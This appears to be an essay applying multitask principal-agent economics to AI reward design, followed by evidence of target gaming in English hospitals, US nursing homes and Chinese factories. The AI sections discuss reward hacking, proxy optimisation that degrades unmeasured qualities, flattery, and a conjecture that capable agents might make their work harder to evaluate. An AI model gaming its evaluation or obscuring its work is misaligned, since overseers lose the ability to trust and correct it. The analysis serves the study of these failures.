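Holmstrom and Milgrom had justified the straight-line bonus in 1987 by proving that it is the best kind of contract in a version of the model where the agent adjusts his effort continuously and watches his results accumulate.

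Effort costs the technician C(t₁, t₂), which rises more and more steeply. He also dislikes risk, so an uncertain income is worth less to him than its average. With the utility function in the model, the difference is half his risk aversion ρ times the variance of his pay:

technician's payoff = a·t₁ + b − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ρσ²a²

The manager receives the value of the work, B(t₁, t₂), and pays the wage. The wage cancels out when the two payoffs are added together:

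joint surplus = B − C − ½ρσ²a²

The fixed amount b only determines how the two of them share the surplus, so the best bonus rate is the one that maximizes the surplus, given how the technician will respond.

#### Deriving the best bonus

Subscripts denote derivatives, so C₁ is the cost of adding a little more t₁, and C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one effort raises the cost of adding more of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the two tasks compete.

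The technician adds effort to each task until the next unit costs him as much as it earns:

C₁ = a and C₂ = 0

The second condition assumes that he would put some care into lasting repairs without a bonus, perhaps because he takes pride in them. He stops when more care would become unpleasant.

Raising the bonus increases t₁, which makes care more tiring, so t₂ falls until C₂ is zero again. For every extra unit of t₁, t₂ drops by C₁₂/C₂₂. To get that extra unit, the manager must raise the bonus rate by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂.

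At the best rate, the net value of one more unit of t₁ equals the cost of the extra risk:

B₁ − a − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ = ρσ²a·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

On the left, B₁ is the value of the extra fast work, a is what that work costs the technician, and the last term is the value of the care he gives up. Solving for a gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of rewarding speed minus the damage to the unmeasured task. The denominator reduces the bonus further when the technician is more averse to risk, the measure is noisier, or his effort responds weakly to pay.

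If the technician doesn't mind risk and the measure has no noise, the denominator becomes 1 but the numerator doesn't change, so the bonus should still be less than B₁. If C₁₂ is negative, working on one task makes the other easier, and the bonus should be higher than B₁ when there is no risk.

#### What a strong bonus does

Suppose that a unit of either effort is worth 1 to the manager and the cost is

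C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂

The last two terms mean the technician enjoys some work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and C₁₂ is 0.5. With a perfect measure of speed, the formula gives a bonus of 0.5, half the value of a unit of speed.

| Bonus rate | Effort on speed | Effort on lasting repairs | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

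Paying a bonus equal to the full value of speed eliminates care for lasting repairs and is no better than paying no bonus. Even the best bonus achieves less than the 2.67 the manager could reach if she could measure and reward both tasks. Noise lowers the best bonus rate further, from 0.5 to about 0.29 if ρσ² is 1.

The formula can also give a negative bonus. If a unit of lasting repair were worth more than 2, the manager would do best to charge the technician for speed. But the technician could easily avoid the charge by working slowly on purpose, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best incentive can then be zero, even for a desirable and perfectly measurable activity.

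In one of their results, a homeowner hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without them. The builder cares only about how much he works in total, and will willingly do a certain amount for a fixed fee. Without a bonus, he doesn't mind how he divides his effort, so he follows her wishes. Any bonus for punctuality makes him put all his effort into finishing on time. Fixed pay is therefore best even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

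This might explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify quality more precisely. But Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that another plausible explanation is that homeowners often change the design halfway through. The result also depends on the builder doing as he is told when he has nothing to gain either way. A builder who prefers to work quickly would need some other reason to be careful.

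In a review of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) calls this problem multi-tasking and predicts from it that employers will seldom use explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where employees have many ways to shift their effort.

### Measures that point the wrong way

A manager may not be able to measure the tasks separately. She may have only one number, which responds to everything the technician does but in the wrong proportions. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that base pay on something other than the principal's objective. These contracts generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even from an agent who is indifferent to risk. How far they fall short depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

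A simple case shows what kind of relationship matters. Let the cost be ½t₁² + ½t₂², so that the tasks no longer compete, and let the work again be worth t₁ + t₂. The manager pays a bonus on the measure g₁t₁ + g₂t₂. The technician then chooses t₁ = a·g₁ and t₂ = a·g₂, so his effort follows the proportions in the measure. The best the manager can do is

a = (g₁ + g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

| Points per unit of speed | Points per unit of lasting repair | Best bonus rate | Share of the possible surplus |
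|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 10% |

In the last row, careful repairs lower the score, as they would if the measure were tickets closed per day. The manager gets only a tenth of the possible surplus, even though the measure contains no noise. The percentage is the square of the cosine of the angle between the measure and the true value, drawn as arrows. In model training, a small step of fixed length along the gradient of a measure raises the true objective in proportion to the same cosine, and lowers it if the angle is more than 90 degrees.

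A high correlation between a measure and its goal in past records can be misleading. On days when customers report easy faults, technicians close more tickets and solve more problems. The easy faults produce this correlation, so it doesn't show that a technician who starts rushing will solve more problems. Likewise, a reward model's scores may closely match human judgments of an earlier model's answers, while the easiest ways to raise those scores add nothing that the judges value.

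*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) distinguishes two properties of performance measures. Risk comes from noise in the measure, and distortion comes from rewarding the wrong mix of actions. A very precise measure can be badly distorted, as the last row of the table shows. The distinction is useful for trained models because distortion applies to them much more directly than risk does.

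### Several principals

Many agents answer to several people who want different things, rather than to one manager who sets the bonus. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) extended the principal-agent model to principals who try to influence the same agent simultaneously and independently. In one of its examples, a sales agent represents several manufacturers. Even if their products don't compete directly, the manufacturers have conflicting interests in how the agent divides his marketing effort.

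When several principals share an agent, they together induce whatever action the agent takes at the lowest possible cost. But principals acting separately induce an efficient action only if they could have reached the ideal outcome at its ideal cost by colluding. Hidden effort and risk usually make that impossible.

*Common Agency and Coordination*, by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, models interest groups (the principals) lobbying a government under complete information. If each group's offer truthfully reflects how much it values each action the government could take, the equilibrium is efficient, so disagreement among principals is not enough to cause waste.

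According to *Principles versus principal*, Avinash Dixit showed in 1996 that principals can undermine each other's incentives when they cannot observe the agent's effort. Each principal encourages effort on the tasks it cares about and insures the risk-averse agent against bad results on the rest.

The linear model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two managers share a technician, and only the first values speed, at 1 per unit. Let the cost of speed be ½t₁² and ρσ² be 1. A single manager who cared about speed would set the bonus at 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The second manager gains nothing from speed, but she can make the technician's income steadier by charging him when he closes many tickets and compensating him when he closes few. He values the insurance, so he will accept lower fixed pay from her. Each manager's best rate satisfies

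value of speed to this manager − her rate = ρσ² × total rate

Adding this up over n managers gives

total rate = total value / (1 + nρσ²)

With two managers, the first pays the technician 2/3 per unit of speed and the second charges 1/3, leaving a total of 1/3. This incentive is as weak as the one a single manager would give a technician twice as averse to risk. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes monitoring that depends on results to strengthen the incentive, but only for agents whose aversion to risk falls quickly enough as they grow richer.

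If ρ is zero, the total rate equals the full value of speed and the effect disappears. A language model has no income to insure, so this mechanism shouldn't arise between a team that scores helpfulness and a team that scores safety. But Ichihara and colleagues found that scores with a wider spread count for more, so either team could gain influence over the model by stretching its scale, even if no one had decided that its objective matters more.

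### When optimising part of an objective does harm

Holmstrom and Milgrom ask how strongly to reward a measurable task. In AI development, by contrast, an optimiser often keeps raising a score as far as it can. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when this must eventually leave the principal worse off.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that the principal cares about. The system's objective, called the proxy, includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. They make four main assumptions:

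- The principal's utility rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A resource constraint limits the attributes together, and raising any one of them uses up some of the resource.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The system changes the world gradually and continues until the proxy reaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

One proof shows that if a system optimizing a proxy settles at some state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still reduce one of those attributes to get more of something the proxy measures. This might be acceptable if the minimum is tolerable or the neglected attributes matter little.

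Their main theorem gives two conditions for serious harm. First, moving too far in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility at least u must be compact for every u. This holds, for example, if extra units of each attribute bring less and less utility relative to the resource they use, and some further technical conditions are met. Second, at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimisation pushes utility below any given level, whichever J attributes the principal chose and whatever algorithm the system uses.

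#### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system. The example has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, and keeps the two values in each pair equal.

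| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the other two are plentiful. Utility peaks when the proxy reaches 10. After that, utility falls as the proxy rises, and the last 1% gain in the proxy lowers utility by almost 2 points. Someone who checked the system only while utility was rising would have good evidence that the proxy worked.

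The loss in this example is limited because no attribute falls below zero. Harm can be unlimited only if an attribute can fall without limit. Suppose utility is 2 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂) and the two attributes can't add up to more than zero. If both start at zero, raising s₁ to 3 forces s₂ down to −3, and utility falls from 0 to about −18. With a floor of −1 on s₂, utility could not fall below about −1.1. Many qualities of a model's answers have such floors. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, but a medical assistant with 0% accuracy would still be a disaster.

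The theorem also describes what happens in the limit. Developers who stop training early, or who penalise distance from the starting model, may never get past the point where the proxy helps, but they can't use the theorem to find that point.

#### Conditions that avoid the harm

When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax their assumptions, they find that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility if the system can keep every attribute outside the proxy constant and the proxy correctly values the attributes it includes. Keeping those other attributes constant is hard in practice because there are many of them and nobody has listed them.

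The principal can also intervene regularly by changing the proxy or switching the system off, but this alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the system might destroy much of a neglected attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the principal can respond, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

Intervention helps if the system is efficient, meaning that it gives up neglected attributes only when doing so improves the proxy. The principal should then build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, the extra utility per unit of resource used. Small, efficient improvements in that proxy are certain to raise utility. The principal can repeat this with a new proxy as sensitivities change, provided the system doesn't move too far between checks.

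In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start, revenue and engagement have sensitivities of 0.5, and diversity and well-being have about 0.07, so the designers chose the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee ends, so an observant principal would stop there. Further from such a balance, regular intervention combined with a ban on disturbing other attributes reaches the best state, if each new proxy includes both the most and the least sensitive attributes.

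All of these remedies require the principal to know something about the attributes the proxy leaves out. They are hard to apply to a hidden trade-off because nobody is checking the sensitivity of the attribute that is falling.

### Under-investment as an equilibrium

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model directly to AI systems. They claim that any optimised AI agent will under-invest in qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whichever training method its developers use.

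Their model gives the agent a fixed budget of effort to divide among N qualities. The evaluation covers K of them, with K smaller than N. More effort on a quality improves it, but by less and less. The principal values quality i at wᵢ per unit, and the evaluation rewards a covered quality at rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities with these weights:

- covered quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
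- uncovered quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Wang and Huang call λ the alignment gap. It measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's objectives, determines the agent's behaviour. This λ is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier in the previous section. For each quality, Wang and Huang also define a distortion index Dᵢ, the quality's weight in the agent's behaviour divided by its true value wᵢ.

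#### A worked example

In one example, the principal values two qualities equally, so both have w = 1. Each quality is the square root of the effort the agent puts into it, and the total effort is 1. The evaluation covers only the first quality, with a reward weight of 0.8. The alignment gap is 0.5.

The agent's weight on the first quality is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Its weight on the second is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Since both qualities have a true value of 1, these weights are also their distortion indices.

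The agent divides its effort so that a little more of it would add the same amount on either quality:

0.9 / (2√e₁) = 0.5 / (2√e₂)

Effort is therefore proportional to the square of the weight. The first quality gets 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25), or about 76%.

| | Ideal | Agent's choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on first quality | 50% | 76% | +26 points |
| Level of first quality | 0.707 | 0.874 | +24% |
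| Level of second quality | 0.707 | 0.486 | −31% |
| Total value | 1.414 | 1.360 | −4% |

The unmeasured quality falls by almost a third, but total value falls by only 4%. Near the ideal point, an extra unit of effort is worth about the same on either quality, so moving a little effort from one to the other reduces total value only slightly. The total can look reassuring even if the people who depend on the unmeasured quality are much worse off.

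#### Correcting the index

These figures contradict part (c) of Wang and Huang's first corollary, which predicts that the agent will under-invest in a covered quality if its index is below 1. The index is below 1 whenever the reward weight is lower than the true value. The first quality has an index of 0.9, but it gets 50% more effort than it should.

The mistake is to compare the index with 1. Multiplying all of the agent's weights by the same number has no effect on how it divides a fixed budget. Only the index relative to those of other qualities matters. The correct threshold follows from the conditions for the best division of effort. If g′ is the extra quality from a little more effort, then

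agent's choice: Dᵢ·wᵢ·g′(effort chosen) = μ*

ideal choice: wᵢ·g′(ideal effort) = μ

Here μ* and μ are the marginal values of the budget in the two problems. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the agent puts too much effort into quality i exactly when Dᵢ is greater than μ*/μ. In the example, this threshold is about 0.73, between the indices of 0.9 and 0.5.

Part (b) of the corollary, which predicts over-investment whenever the index is above 1, fails for the same reason. If three equally valued qualities have indices of 1.1, 3 and 0.5, the first gets only about 12% of the effort instead of a third, because most of the effort goes to the second.

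Uncovered qualities still get less than their ideal effort, so the main claim about them holds. They all have the lowest index, 1 − λ, and every covered quality has a higher one. If the lowest index were not below the threshold, no quality would get less than its ideal effort and some would get more, which would exceed the budget. Developers can still use the index to rank qualities by how far effort departs from the ideal, at least if more effort improves each quality in the same way.

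But the claim follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the model, each quality depends only on its own share of effort, so work on a covered quality can't improve an uncovered one. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers would weaken the distortion, but argue that some distortion would remain. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a reward for one task can increase effort on another if the tasks support each other. Under-investment also means only that a quality ends up lower than the principal would have chosen. Under the covariance law, an unscored quality can still improve during training.

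#### Tools and coverage

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls further behind as agents gain tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's files. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, which is whether the agent uses it properly. Pairs of tools add more, because the agent might misuse the output of one as the input to another. If a fraction α of pairs interact, the number of qualities with T tools is at least

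N = T + α·T(T − 1)/2

If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, but their proof doesn't establish this, because an evaluation that covers nothing gives every quality the same index and causes no distortion.

Extending the worked example shows what its conclusion depends on. Suppose that every pair of tools interacts, all qualities matter equally, and the developers can run three checks per tool. In one version, each check keeps a reward weight of 0.8. In the other, the total reward stays proportional to the number of qualities, so each check counts for more as the share of qualities checked falls.

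| Tools | Qualities | Checks | Coverage | Value lost, fixed weight per check | Value lost, concentrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 210 | 60 | 29% | 4.1% | 18% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 300 | 6% | 1.6% | 51% |

With a fixed weight per check, the loss first rises and then falls as the checks cover a smaller share of the qualities, because the few covered qualities can attract only a little of the effort. With concentrated reward, the loss rises to half the total value. Concentrated reward may be closer to ordinary practice, since developers often train as hard on a narrow set of tests as on a broad one. Wang and Huang would need a similar assumption to support their conclusion.

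Counting qualities also treats every pair of tools as equally important. If a few interactions cause most of the serious failures, developers can get much better coverage by checking those than they would estimate from the count.

One objection is that a single reward model could judge all of an agent's work. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback and so covers only one quality. But in their own model, the agent responds to one number, the weighted sum of all the covered qualities. If a reward model weighted every quality correctly, its single score would cause no distortion. Getting those weights right is difficult, but using a single score doesn't make it impossible.

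They suggest giving the same model more tools to test directly whether the qualities that nobody scores get worse, but they don't report doing this. They also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. They call this the Campbell regime, after Donald Campbell, and say they haven't proved the conjecture.

### What "effort" means in a network

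For a technician, effort is time and attention. A trained model has several limited resources, and each resembles effort in some respects.

Output length is the clearest case. If a model may write only 4,000 tokens, those it uses for a polite introduction can't go into checking a calculation. The computation a model uses while answering is limited in the same way, and Wang and Huang call this the agent's budget. When Liu and colleagues trained models to write shorter answers, accuracy dropped, which fits this interpretation. But many trade-offs involve no such budget. Telling a user he is wrong takes about as many tokens as telling him he is right. Wang and Huang use their model to explain flattery as over-investment in user satisfaction, but a flattering answer needn't take any effort away from an accurate one, since the language model is choosing between two different answers.

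Capacity is a looser match for working hours. A small network may have to represent one skill less well to represent another better, but skills share parameters, so developers can't divide the parameters between objectives. If a skill declines because of interference, that also doesn't show that the network has run out of capacity.

The training budget limits the number of gradient steps, so steps that developers use on one kind of data are unavailable for another, just as a trainee's hours are. But a single step can improve several objectives at once, so those objectives may not have to compete for steps.

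The closest counterpart to the shared cost in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model may be the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For small changes, the KL penalty rises with the square of the change, so it acts like a cost of effort that becomes steeper. Suppose that training rewards only the first of two scores. By the covariance law, each point gained on the first changes the second by about

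Cov(r₁, r₂) / Var(r₁)

This ratio corresponds to −C₁₂/C₂₂ in the technician's case. In the earlier example of long correct answers and short wrong ones, it is −0.168/0.21 = −0.8, so training on accuracy alone would reduce brevity by 0.8 points for each point of accuracy gained. If the developers valued the two equally, the net benefit of rewarding accuracy would be only 0.2 per point. The ratio changes as training proceeds, whereas the technician's costs stay fixed in the economic model.

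#### Where the comparison with a worker fails

The most obvious difference between a worker and a model is risk. Workers demand compensation when their pay depends on luck, so the best bonus is smaller when the measure of their performance is noisier. A model has no income and no aversion to risk. Random errors in scores slow its training, but they tend to average out over many answers. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them. If a reward model always scores long answers too high, more training will lead to longer answers.

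Holmstrom and Milgrom anticipated part of this difference. They note that their analysis doesn't require risk aversion, and that a measure the agent can manipulate at some cost can lead to exactly the same best incentive as a noisy one. The case for a weaker reward therefore still applies to trained models, though for a different reason, and the distortion in the numerator of their formula doesn't depend on risk.

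Employers also have to overcome workers' own goals, whereas designers set an AI system's goal, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. In principle, the designer and the system cooperate from the start. Conflict arises once the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted, and the multitask lesson then applies. A developer of self-driving cars may have to reward speed less than she could, or not at all, because she can't reliably reward considerate driving.

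The economic model also assumes that the agent finds the best response to its incentives. Training may not find it, because training can only strengthen answers that appear in its samples, so it may miss a distortion that would raise the reward and that a clever employee would spot.

A worker understands much that her contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person on the same terms walks around it. Courts and customs fill the gaps in her contract, so she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation by breaking the vase, and she would probably feel guilty as well.

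Pretraining may give a language model some of this understanding, since human text is full of such norms, but it doesn't supply the sanctions that deter a worker from breaking them to earn a bonus. If careful answers tend to score lower than careless ones, further training will make them rarer, even if the model could explain why care matters.

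## Evidence from hospitals, factories and schools

An organisation's figures may improve because staff got better at the measured work, shifted effort away from other work, as the multitask model predicts, or altered the records. All three can happen at once, and the published figure alone can't distinguish them. Identifying real gains requires comparing the figure with an independent record and examining the work it leaves out.

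### Star ratings in English health care

In 2001, the Department of Health in England began publishing annual star ratings for trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulance services and other care. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results up to 2004. Each trust received a single rating based on about fifty kinds of target, with emphasis on a few key ones. Managers of poorly rated trusts faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, so their health services offer a rough comparison.

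Reported waits in England fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

The ambulance figures suggest that the ratings mattered more than the targets. From 1996, ambulance trusts had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became a key part of the star rating in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

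Patients reported longer waits in A&E than the official figures showed. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients can misremember how long they waited, so the gap doesn't measure false recording. The survey figure rose by eight points, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

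#### Altered records and neglected patients

Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Normally, the number of calls declines unevenly as response times get longer. In a trust that had changed its records, the number jumped at eight minutes and then dropped, as if staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes. Trusts also had room to adjust which emergency calls they classed as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% in that category and others more than 50%.

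Hospital waiting lists had similar problems. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the staff responsible were juniors following a mistaken procedure, while others seem to have misstated the figures deliberately. When another auditor made spot checks at 41 trusts, it found errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. Treating every error as deliberate would therefore have greatly overestimated the dishonesty.

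One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. New patients did get earlier appointments, so the hospital had diverted effort rather than altered its records.

Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured A&E waits. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of entering, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies. Another target gave hospitals twelve hours to move an emergency patient into a bed, and staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

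#### Pass marks and rising targets

A pass mark gives an organisation little reason to exceed it. Ambulance trusts tended to reach their 75% target and stop there, and critics alleged that some reached it by moving depots from the countryside into towns. Rural patients would then wait longer, even as the average improved.

Setting each year's target from the previous year's results creates a different problem, because managers who do very well can expect a harder target next time. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove as saying that a wise Soviet factory director fulfilled the plan by 105%, but never by 125%. They point out that fixing either problem tends to worsen the other. A single national target brings back the pass mark, while targets based on past results give managers a reason to hold back.

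Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. Trusts supplied most of the figures that determined their own ratings, and ministers had little reason to look for errors in favourable figures. The evidence of gaming came from scattered inspections and inquiries, so it shows that the problem was significant but not how common it was. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a London School of Economics (LSE) account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the approach cut waiting times. These judgements can both be right, since waits can fall while other things get worse.

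### The four-hour limit and patients' deaths

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined whether the A&E limit helped or harmed the patients it affected, using data on 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. At the time, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, compared with the average of $140 it earned for treating a patient.

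The limit applied to every public hospital in England, and nobody had systematic records of waits from before it began. Gruber and colleagues therefore had no untreated group to compare. They relied instead on a large spike in the number of patients leaving just before the four-hour mark:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving after each length of stay, ignoring stays between 180 and 400 minutes, where the limit was likely to have changed behaviour.
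2. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in that gap if there had been no limit.
3. They fitted similar curves to admissions, costs and deaths, to estimate what would have happened to patients at each point.
4. They compared these estimates with what actually happened to the patients who left in the last hour before the limit.

The last step needs a correction, because the limit changes which patients leave in that hour. Patients with longer stays tend to be sicker. Suppose that 75% of the people leaving in that hour would have done so anyway and have a 2% risk of death, while the limit has brought forward the other 25%, whose risk is 4%. These figures are invented. Without any effect on care, the expected death rate is

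0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 4% = 2.5%

If the observed rate is 2.2%, the limit has saved lives, although a careless comparison with the original 2% would make it look harmful.

Gruber and colleagues estimate that the limit shortened stays by 21 minutes on average for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those who left within four hours only because of it. Doctors ordered slightly more tests, and the share of patients admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or days in hospital, so doctors seem to have admitted many of these patients just to meet the limit. The admissions still cost the government money, and total spending per patient over 30 days rose by about 5%.

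Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year, the reduction was about 3%. Gruber and colleagues kept the estimates of 21 minutes and 14% in the version they published in 2023.

#### Why fewer patients died

Either faster care or the extra admissions could have saved these patients. Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses and found that the limit shortened stays most for the most serious conditions, which also had the largest falls in deaths but no larger rise in admissions than other conditions. They also found that on days when the wards were full, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much as on days when the wards had space. Both findings suggest that faster care saved lives.

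The size of this link is less certain. The 2019 version associates each minute saved with a fall of 0.001 percentage points in deaths. That comes to about 0.02 points over the 19 minutes it uses in the calculation, but the text gives 2.2, and the main estimate is 0.4.

The method also assumes that staff didn't choose which patients to hurry according to their health. Gruber and colleagues tested this by checking characteristics that the limit couldn't have changed. Age and arrival by ambulance showed no sign of selection. Hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimated benefit too small. False times don't explain the result either, because their final digits suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of records.

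A more important gap is that the study compares patients inside A&E departments, so it would not count harm to somebody waiting in an ambulance outside, or to a patient whose operation the hospital had cancelled to free up staff. The finding that the limit saved lives in A&E in 2011–13 is therefore compatible with the harm Bevan and Hood describe elsewhere in the health service a decade earlier.

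Other evidence on speed is mixed. A study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018 found one extra death for every 82 people who waited six to eight hours for admission, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*. People who wait longer may differ in other ways, so the wait may not have caused the extra deaths. In Australia, a study of 16 hospitals before and after a similar four-hour rule found that crowding fell, but the effect on deaths within 30 days was still unclear, according to Open Forum.

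### Report cards in nursing homes

In April 2002, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six states, and it extended the programme nationwide that November. The scores covered only some aspects of quality. The economist Susan Feng Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes improved on those aspects and got worse on others. She found no evidence that they had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they had moved effort from the unscored aspects to the scored ones.

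Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, shows where the losses were, using the records of 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Lu compared the change in the pilot states after April with the change in other states over the same months. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home, many of which the published scores leave out, and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard.

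| What Lu measured | In the published scores? | Change linked to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems | Yes | Down about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6% |
| Residents confined to bed | Yes | Down |
| Residents who need help with daily activities | Yes | No clear change |
| Citations for other aspects of nursing care | No | No clear change |
| Citations for quality of life and administration | No | Up |
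| All citations | Partly | Up 1.2 per inspection |

Lu attributes the contrast between the two kinds of unpublished quality to how nurses work. Some unpublished aspects of care depend on the same activities as the published ones, so improving one helps the other, while others compete for the same nurses' time. The two effects may have cancelled out within nursing care, while competition for time had the larger effect elsewhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern if some tasks support each other and others don't.

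Inspectors in the pilot states could also have become stricter once the programme drew attention to quality, which would raise citations without any change in the homes. But strictness alone would probably have raised citations for nursing care too, and those didn't rise. Non-profit homes responded in much the same way as commercial ones, so the profit motive isn't needed to explain the shift.

Lu doesn't claim that residents were worse off overall. Her data show which aspects of care got worse, but they don't measure how much that mattered to residents. If the published aspects of care matter most to residents' health, moving effort towards them could be a sensible use of limited staff. Helping a resident get out of bed, for example, may matter more than avoiding an extra citation for administration.

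#### Scores that homes report themselves

Nursing homes supply the data for many of their published scores, so false reporting could explain some of their improvement. Konetzka, Davila and colleagues, in *The Quality Measures Domain in Nursing Home Compare*, note that reported rates of harm to residents dropped dramatically after the scores were first published. They question the scores of homes that do well on their own data but badly in inspections. *Under pressure* (2019) examined why some nursing homes had failed to improve, and found little evidence that poor or insufficient hiring was to blame. It describes false reporting as a strong possibility but has no direct evidence of it.

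This doubt applies less to Lu's findings that rely on inspectors. The increase in citations would remain even if all the gains in the published scores were false. But then homes would have got worse at unpublished work without getting better at published work, and diverted effort would explain the decline less well.

### Performance pay for medical groups

Rewards sometimes have little effect on either the rewarded work or the rest. In *Can You Get What You Pay For?* (2010), Kathleen Mullen, Richard Frank and Meredith Rosenthal studied medical groups in California after a large health insurer started paying them for good results on selected measures of care. They compared changes in quality at these groups with changes at groups outside the scheme, on both rewarded and unrewarded measures. They found no major improvement in the rewarded care and no notable disruption of the rest.

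This is not evidence against the multitask model, because an incentive has to change behaviour before it can divert effort. A bonus that produces little improvement leaves little for the model to explain. Lu draws on their argument that providers compare the reward for improving a measure with the cost of doing so. She uses it to explain why nursing homes did no better at helping residents manage daily activities by themselves, since even excellent nursing may not restore the mobility residents need to do so.

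### Piece rates in Chinese factories

The effect of a single reward is easier to isolate in a factory than in a hospital or nursing home, which faces many pressures at once. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Chinese factories with more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. The researchers introduced a bonus for each item produced and also measured quality, which did not affect the bonus. Workers produced more, but quality fell.

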